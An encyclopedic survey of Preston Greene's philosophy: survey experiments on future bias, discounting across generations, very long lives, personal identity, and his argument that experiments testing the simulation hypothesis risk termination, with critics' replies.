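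Philosophers had generally assumed that people are future-biased only about their own pleasures and pains. Greene, Latham, Miller and Norton tested this assumption more directly in *Hedonic and Non-Hedonic Bias Toward the Future* (2021). They gave people short stories a little like Parfit's and asked when they would prefer an event to happen. Some events were hedonic, meaning pleasant or painful, and others were non-hedonic, like a betrayal you never discover, which may make your life worse without hurting. Most participants were future-biased about other people's pleasures and pains too, although less strongly. The group suspected that participants had imagined themselves in the other person's place, which is harder to do with Caruso's anonymous stranger. In a later abstract on PhilPeople, they describe preferences about non-hedonic events and other people as "more nuanced" than philosophers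 had supposed.

In that experiment the past and future events were equally good or bad, so a slight preference could have decided the answer. *On Preferring that Overall, Things are Worse* used Parfit's ratio of ten to one instead. Greene and colleagues recruited 522 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept 302 after excluding those who skipped questions or failed an attention check. Some participants imagined being an astronaut halfway through a ten-year voyage who wakes up unsure whether the food dispenser has already served their favorite meal ten times or will serve it once, tomorrow. Others read the same story about their most disliked meal, or about an astronaut named Freddie. Each person saw only one version.

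| Meal | Future-biased answer | Opposite answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own favorite | 12.9% | 65.7% | 21.4% |
| Own most disliked | 62.5% | 18.2% | 19.3% |
| Freddie's favorite | 16.2% | 64.9% | 18.9% |
| Freddie's most disliked | 77.1% | 12.9% | 10.0% |

The researchers had predicted that people would be future-biased about their own meals but not about Freddie's. Instead, the answers depended on whether the meals were good or bad. Most people preferred ten bad meals in the past to one in the future, even for Freddie, but they also preferred ten good meals in the past to one in the future. If every meal counts equally, the first preference implies giving a past bad meal less than a tenth of the weight of a future one, and the second implies giving a past good meal more than a tenth of the weight of a future one.

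In *How Much Do We Discount Past Pleasures?* (2022), Greene, Latham and colleagues asked whether future bias about pleasures is "fragile", so that it only decides between equal pleasures, or "robust" enough to outweigh a larger pleasure in the past. For most people, a past pleasure ten times as large was enough to overcome the bias. This result counts against Sullivan's claim, in a 2018 book, that we give no value to past pleasures or pains. It also means that most people wouldn't give up ten cookies for a later morsel to avoid regret, though they might still regret choosing three cookies over two later ones.

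A survey can refute an argument that relies on a false claim about what people prefer, although it can't establish that a preference is rational, since most people could be making the same mistake. Greene and his colleagues accept that their survey undermines the argument from how we feel about other people, which Greene himself had made. In its place, they suggest that if past experiences matter less because they are past, this should apply to pleasures as much as to pains, so the difference they found between the two may be a sign that future bias is arbitrary or a product of emotion. A defender of future bias could answer that people are rational about pains and give past pleasures too much weight. The experiment also involved unpleasant dinners, which are much milder than surgery without anesthetic, and it excluded 42% of participants.

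### Discounting and future generations

Greene's two papers on discounting bring his time neutrality into debates with social scientists. *'Pure' Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* (2021) replies to the philosopher Craig Callender, who defends non-exponential discounting. Greene agrees that if it is ever rational to discount one's own future pleasures, non-exponential discounting can be as rational as exponential discounting, but he thinks the right discount rate is zero. "Social bias, not time bias" (2024) concerns the welfare of future generations. The choice of rate matters greatly there because at 2% a year, welfare a century from now gets only about 14% of the weight of welfare today. Some economists, whom Greene calls descriptivists, want the rate to reflect people's actual preferences. Greene doubts that impatience about one's own pleasures is relevant. Someone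 who wants a cookie today doesn't want to wait for it, but nobody personally waits several generations for a benefit that goes to other people. If we favor people alive now because we feel closer to them, we need to ask whether that partiality is fair, and we can't settle that by studying impatience.

### Long lives and survival

Future bias also affects how people think about death. Anthony Brueckner and John Martin Fischer used it to explain why we mind the time after our deaths more than the time before our births, though we don't exist in either. Death deprives us of future pleasures, while an earlier birth would only have given us more past ones. If Greene is right that future bias is irrational, it can't justify this difference in attitude.

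In "It Doesn't Matter Because One Day It Will End" (2021), Greene considers the despairing thought in the title. He reviews three arguments for it from earlier philosophers and finds the objections to them persuasive, but he thinks there are other plausible arguments. Someone who gives no weight to the past can easily come to despair, because everything she enjoys will be worthless to her once it is over. A time-neutral person can reply that a good life is still just as good after it ends.

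"Value in Very Long Lives" (2017) addresses the opposite worry, that a much longer life would become unbearable. Some philosophers argue that boredom would be unavoidable, and that a life without death would be worse than a mortal one. Greene replies by appealing to fading memory, limited foresight and the scarcity of time. Someone who has forgotten a novel after three hundred years can enjoy it again, and someone who can't foresee the next century still has surprises ahead of her. Time can also remain scarce, since a friend may move away or a season may end however many years she has left. These points work best for people with memories like ours, because someone who remembered everything would have more reason to fear boredom.

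Whether anyone could have such a life depends partly on what it takes to remain the same person. Suppose a machine scans your body, destroys it and builds an exact duplicate somewhere else. Philosophers disagree about whether you have traveled or died, and many rely on their intuitions about such cases. Greene and Sullivan's 2022 chapter proposes using meditative traditions to detect biases in those intuitions. If the feeling of being a single, lasting self is one of these biases, it would be a poor reason to reject a theory of survival.

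Greene takes the question furthest in "We Will All Live Forever", which PhilPeople still listed as forthcoming in June 2026. His case against the usual secular view of death rests on developments in cosmology and theories of personal identity. On psychological theories of identity, you survive if someone in the future has mental states that continue yours in the right way, even in a different body. Cosmology matters because a large enough universe might contain such a person, without any need for a soul or a god. The difficulty is deciding what counts as the right way. If survival requires that your present mental states cause the later ones, a distant duplicate who arose by chance would only resemble you, however large the universe is.

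## Why does Greene warn against testing whether we live in a simulation?

In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, Greene argues that if our world were a computer simulation and we found out, the people running it might shut it down. The paper appeared online in the journal *Erkenntnis* in 2018 and in print in 2020. Between those dates, he also made the argument in the *New York Times*.

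The argument builds on one that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003. An ancestor simulation is a computer simulation of the history of the population that runs it. If one unsimulated civilization runs *N* of them, each with a population like its own, then *N*/(*N* + 1) of these populations are simulated. That share is half with one simulation and 99.9% with 999. Greene cites a conservative estimate that a single computer could simulate all of human history a million times a second, so *N* could be enormous. If only one civilization in a thousand ran simulations, but it ran a million, there would still be about a thousand simulated populations for every unsimulated one.

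Bostrom needs two assumptions to get from these shares to a conclusion about us. One is that a computer can have a conscious mind if it carries out the right computations. The other is that if most people in situations indistinguishable from yours are simulated, you should believe that you probably are too. He concludes that at least one of three things is true: nearly all civilizations die out before they can run ancestor simulations, nearly all of the survivors choose not to run them, or we are almost certainly living in one.

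Greene reads Bostrom as recommending that we split our confidence among the three possibilities, which would make the chance that we are simulated about one in three. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, refers only to a "substantial probability" and says he tends to avoid giving a number.

### Why a discovery might end the world

Greene first considers why anyone would run ancestor simulations. Historians and social scientists would want to know what would have happened if events had gone differently. To find out what caused the First World War, for example, they could simulate the years before it many times, vary the starting conditions and look for trends. Someone who just wants to experience the war for entertainment needs only one or a few simulations. Greene therefore assumes that if we are in an ancestor simulation, it is at least as likely to be for research as for entertainment.

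Research that uses simulations of history depends on the simulated people behaving as unsimulated people would. If we discovered that our world was simulated and this changed the course of our history, the simulators could no longer use that history to learn how their own might have gone. A study of how world wars affect political systems, for example, would become unreliable. Greene allows an exception for simulations designed to study what people do when they find out they are simulated.

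The simulators might then end the simulation. Greene bases this on current practice, in which programmers usually find it simpler and safer to stop and restart a faulty program than to have it modify itself while running. He admits that advanced programmers might work differently, but changing our psychology or our laws of physics to solve the problem would risk making the simulation irrelevant to whatever they were studying.

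Philosophical arguments about simulations don't carry this risk, because people in an unsimulated world would come up with the same arguments. The danger comes from observations that could only occur in a simulation. Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019) make the same distinction in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*. They think undeniable glitches could lead to termination but philosophical speculation could not.

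### Testing for a simulation

In 2012, the physicists Silas Beane, Zohreh Davoudi and Martin Savage proposed an experiment of the kind that worries Greene. If the simulators' computer has finite resources, it may have to divide space and time into a grid, and the grid might leave traces in the highest-energy cosmic rays. The physicists thought current technology might detect these traces if our simulation is fairly crude.

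Greene compares testing whether we live in a simulation to testing whether a gun is loaded by playing a round of Russian roulette. In what he calls the "boring" result, the gun doesn't fire, which is only weak evidence that it is empty. In the "shocking" result, it fires, which proves it was loaded but kills you. An experiment that finds nothing odd in cosmic rays is similarly boring, because a better simulation could produce the same observations. Anomalies could show that we are simulated, but no experiment could show that we are not, since the simulators could have programmed whatever we observe. The case for the experiment therefore rests almost entirely on the value of the shocking result, which is also the result that might lead the simulators to shut us down.

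Greene doesn't calculate the overall risk, but an example shows how the calculation would work. Say there is a one in three chance that we are in an ancestor simulation and, if we are, an even chance that it is for historical research. If an experiment had a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing such a simulation, and there were a 1 in 10 chance that the simulators would then shut it down, the risk would be 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/1,000 × 1/10, or 1 in 60,000. The last two figures are invented, and most of Greene's critics can be read as arguing that one or the other should be far lower.

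A risk of that size would still matter to Greene, who holds that it is irrational to run an experiment unless it is "exceedingly improbable" that the experiment will destroy us. He thinks scientists already accept this. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened, a safety group concluded that its particle collisions posed no threat. If the group had found even a 0.001% chance of disaster, Greene says, only extreme benefits could have justified going ahead. The loss would be so large that, in expected utility terms, even a tiny chance of it can outweigh a valuable discovery.

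Many people have told Greene that his argument sounds like Pascal's Wager, the argument that we should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. He replies that his argument involves only finite values. If the reward for belief is infinite, even a slight chance that a different god rewards different behavior undermines the calculation. With finite values, one can compare how likely the possibilities are. This answers the logical objection, but his case then depends on how good his guesses about the simulators are.

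Greene describes his conclusions as provisional and calls the shutdown scenario "just one possibility amongst many". He claims to have shown only that the experiments may be a bad bet. He recommends that physicists who want to run them first address the risk of termination, which he thinks they can't do just by citing Bostrom's argument.

### Building simulations of our own

The other danger is that we might one day run ancestor simulations ourselves. If we are already in one, the computer that runs our world would also have to run every world we create, and any worlds their inhabitants create. Unless this nesting were limited, the demand for computing power would grow indefinitely. Bostrom mentioned this possibility in 2003, and the journalist John Tierney later imagined our world ending with the message "Game Over" on the designer's screen.

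We could program our simulations to stop before their inhabitants built any of their own, but then we would have reason to suspect that our simulators had done the same to us. If we allowed a fixed number of levels of simulation, we would have to wonder whether ours was the last.

Greene explores the decision by imagining a computer scientist called Margaret, who has written a program that will simulate her past life millions of times with small variations. Each simulation takes a few seconds to run but seems like real life from the inside. If a simulated Margaret decides to run the program, her simulation ends at once. Otherwise she lives out a natural lifespan. Greene assigns running the program a value of 1 if Margaret is the original and −1 if she is simulated. Not running it has a value of 0.

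Margaret should expect the other Margarets to decide as she does, since they all have the same reasons. Suppose there would be a million simulations and every Margaret runs the program. Then the chance that she is the original is about one in a million, and the evidential expected utility of running it is almost −1. According to evidential decision theory, she should therefore not run it.

A causal theorist asks how likely it is that running the program would end her life. If she puts this probability at *q*, running it is worth (1 − *q*) − *q* = 1 − 2*q*, so she should run it if *q* is less than a half. But *q* rises as she becomes more certain that she will run it, because it becomes more likely that she is simulated. As she becomes more certain that she won't, *q* falls and running it looks safe again. Some causal theorists conclude that their theory gives her no stable answer. Greene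 thinks it would plainly be irrational to run it.

Most of us would think the harm of the world ending far outweighs the benefit of a simulation's results. If the harm is *L* times the benefit, running the simulation has positive expected utility only if the chance of termination is below 1/(1 + *L*), or about one in a million when *L* is a million. Greene therefore doesn't think it helps much that our simulators might permit some nested simulations, or might move us to a paradise when they shut our world down. He compares the paradise idea to "speculative theology".

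One objection is that the same reasoning would rule out all kinds of progress, since a larger population or a colony on another planet would also take more computing power to simulate. Greene answers that these demands are bounded and, in principle, predictable, whereas simulations that contain further simulations multiply unless something stops them.

If Margaret expects not to run the program, and the original Margaret would refuse for the same reasons, then there are no simulations and she is the original. Greene suggests that we can reason the same way: we should not create ancestor simulations, and if we expect not to, we should believe that we are not in one. This reasoning is in tension with his warning to physicists, because the more confident we are that civilizations like ours refrain from creating simulations, the smaller the chance that an experiment could reveal one, and the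 safer the experiment becomes. He can still say that we aren't confident enough to rely on this.

Greene follows Bostrom in holding that our strongest evidence of being simulated would come when we were about to switch on simulations of our own. In *Simulation Expectation*, Thomas (2024) argues that we are much more likely to be simulated than not, but rejects the common idea that running many simulations ourselves must increase the odds. This objection may not affect Margaret's case, because Greene stipulates how her simulations relate to her own life, but it would make the lesson harder to apply to us.

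In 2025, the astrophysicist Franco Vazza argued that a universe like ours couldn't simulate a similar one because the computation would be physically impossible. That would rule out full-scale nesting in universes with our physics. Simulism's *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* objects that this doesn't affect Bostrom's basic premise, and Bostrom makes a similar reply to Vazza in his FAQ. A simulation needs only enough detail to seem real to the people inside, so the simulators could leave out distant objects and fill in small ones when someone looks.

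### The *New York Times* essay

Greene published "Are We Living in a Computer Simulation? Let's Not Find Out" on 10 August 2019, while he was an assistant professor at NTU. Simanaitis (2019) introduced it on his blog, in *Reality a Simulation??*, as the work of a philosopher with "a profound question".

In *Simulation Theory “May Cause the Annihilation of our Universe”*, Robitzki describes the essay's main comparison, which is to a drug trial. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the experimenters know who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo, so this knowledge can't affect the results. People who discovered that they were in a simulation would be like patients who found out which pill they were taking. The comparison explains how a discovery could spoil the data. It is less helpful in explaining why the simulation would then be shut down, because patients aren't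 killed when a drug trial fails.

In the essay, Greene also told readers that the experiments' results would be either boring or extremely dangerous. This repeats the Russian roulette argument with less hedging. The paper says that an experiment "may" have negative expected value, whereas the essay warns that one could "cause the annihilation of our universe". Robitzki contrasted this warning with the interest that Elon Musk and the hacker George Hotz had both expressed in testing the hypothesis and perhaps escaping the simulation.

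### Would the simulators let us find out?

Scott Alexander responded later that month on his blog, Slate Star Codex. His post *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019) argues that simulators who could tell when we had discovered the truth must be watching us closely. They would therefore know about the experiments years in advance, if only because they could read about them in the *New York Times*. If they cared about the results, they could fake them.

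Alexander adds that we would hardly be the first simulated civilization to think of such a test. The simulators would be running thousands or millions of worlds, and they would fix the problem once rather than lose each world when it developed the necessary technology. He also points out that real civilizations presumably wonder whether they are simulated, so a good simulation has to include people who wonder too. Greene already accepts this last point, since he exempts philosophical discussion from his warning.

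The other two points challenge Greene's assumption that an experiment might succeed. His worry about modifying a simulation doesn't support this assumption. Changing our laws of physics would make our history less like the simulators' own, but faking one set of cosmic-ray readings would keep it similar. He could answer that if simulations take as few resources to run as he supposes, it might be easier to delete one and start another than to monitor it. Deletion is a plausible response to a rare fault, but not to a test that most simulated civilizations would eventually try.

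Greene could also say that if the simulators would fake the results, we can't learn from the experiment whether we are simulated. That is a reason not to bother with the experiment, but a much weaker objection than saying it is dangerous. Alexander takes more seriously the concern about how much computing power nested simulations would need, but he expects that by the time it matters we will have superintelligent machines to advise us.

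Bostrom agrees with Greene that we should probably not run an experiment that would show whether we live in a simulation, but he doubts that we could design one. He sees little reason for advanced simulators to use the crude method that the cosmic-ray test would detect, since physicists already use better methods that remove such traces. A uniform grid across the whole observable universe would also waste enormous computing power. He thinks the simulators would be more likely to use intelligent software to generate convincing experiences, and that they could alter our instruments, data files or even memories if something went wrong.

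In the FAQ, Bostrom compares trying to hack the simulation to trying to set off a nuclear explosion by banging two rocks together. The attempt is foolish because it won't work, and it would be more foolish if it could. Greene could accept nearly all of this. His paper ends by suggesting that, if we are in a historical research simulation, it may be best if it is advanced enough to keep us from finding out. But if Bostrom is right, the experiments physicists have proposed are almost certainly harmless, and Greene's warning applies mainly to better experiments that nobody has devised yet.

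### Would they mind if we did?

Braddon-Mitchell and Latham (2024), one of whom is Greene's regular co-author on the time-bias experiments, give the most detailed reply in *Ancestor simulations and the Dangers of Simulation Probes*. They offer a series of arguments, each meant to work even if the ones before it fail.

They begin by questioning whether the simulators care only about unsimulated worlds. If simulations are common enough for us to be in one, there are probably several levels of them. With only two levels, counting the unsimulated world as one, our simulators would have to be unsimulated. With three, and no information about which level we are on, the chance that our simulators are unsimulated is 50%. The chance shrinks with each further level, falling to 10% with eleven. Simulators who suspected that they were simulated themselves would be very interested in what happens when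 a civilization finds out that it is simulated. They might even shut down worlds that seemed unlikely to find out.

Greene's obvious answer is his point about the computing power simulations require. If simulators stop their simulated worlds from creating further simulations, there may be only two levels, and the simulators may know which one they are on.

Suppose, then, that the simulators care only about ordinary events in an unsimulated world. Braddon-Mitchell and Latham argue that discovering we live in a simulation would hardly affect such events. Greene himself says that ordinary beliefs would remain true, so there would still be trees and clouds, and people would still have to deal with wars and climate change. A climate scientist would have no new reason to switch to simulation theory. Many people already believe that someone created the world, and they carry on with their lives.

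This contradicts Greene's claim that a discovery might change the course of history. He states that claim conditionally, so he needs only a reasonable chance of a large effect. Beliefs about a creator have shaped wars, laws and societies, which gives him some support. Braddon-Mitchell and Latham suggest that the culture around those beliefs may be the cause, rather than the beliefs themselves. Neither side has good evidence about how billions of people would react to proof that we live in a simulation.

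Their next argument grants that the effects might be large. Scientists in an unsimulated world could also come to believe that they were simulated, because of a faulty instrument or a quantum fluke. Our history would therefore still be informative, since the simulators could watch us react to a real discovery and learn how their own society would react to a mistaken one.

That shows someone could find our history useful, but not that it would answer our simulators' original question. If patients learn which pill they are taking, a psychologist might be interested in what they do next, but the trial no longer tests the drug. Greene could say the same about a simulation built to study the causes of a war. Whether the simulators would keep it running to study the new question depends on how many resources it uses, which we don't know.

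Finally, Braddon-Mitchell and Latham consider whether a successful experiment might crash the simulation or change its laws. They see no reason to expect this, since it would take terrible programming, and bad programming could destroy us at any time. Nor do they think we should abstain just to be safe. The simulators might instead be waiting for us to make the discovery and end our world if we don't, so a principle of avoiding every possible catastrophe would require us both to run the experiment and not to run it. They conclude that we should go ahead with such experiments.

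Greene can reply here as he does to the comparison with Pascal's Wager. Two possibilities don't cancel out unless they are about equally likely, and he has given a reason to think that researchers would rather their subjects didn't know. He could add that his standard of safety is very demanding. If the four arguments were independent and each had an even chance of being sound, they would still have a 1 in 16 chance of all failing. That would reduce the risk in the earlier example from 1 in 60,000 to about 1 in a million. Someone who wants the chance of destruction to be exceedingly small might still hesitate, though when the risk is this low, the answer depends almost entirely on numbers that nobody can estimate.

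### Would shutdown be so bad?

Greene assumes that the harm of our world ending would be many times greater than the benefit of learning whether we live in a simulation. In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, Saad (2023) agrees that a shutdown could be a catastrophe and thinks researchers have neglected the risk. He doesn't settle whether discovering that we live in a simulation would cause a shutdown, and only cites, in a note, Greene on one side and Alexander, Braddon-Mitchell and Latham on the other.

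Saad points out that the risk matters even if we can't do anything about it. If there is a 0.1% chance of shutdown each year, for instance, our world has about a 37% chance of lasting another thousand years. Benefits that far away are then worth much less in expectation, which weakens the case for prioritizing the distant future.

He also questions how bad shutdown would be from an impartial point of view. It would cut short the lives of everyone then alive, but there will presumably be a last generation anyway, whose lives will also end early. And if the future is going to contain more suffering than happiness, shutdown might be a way to avoid that. In a footnote, Greene considers a referee's suggestion that termination is less terrible if beings like us live on elsewhere. He replies that many cosmologists believe the universe is infinite and contains such beings even if nobody is simulating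 us, yet few people think this makes the destruction of our world acceptable.

That doesn't answer someone who expects the future to be bad overall. But Saad warns that even this person shouldn't rush to trigger a shutdown. He compares them to a passenger on a slowly leaking ship, who may do better to wait and see whether someone fixes the leak or a lifeboat arrives than to jump overboard immediately. An experiment that might end the world can also wait, since we can run it later but can't undo it.
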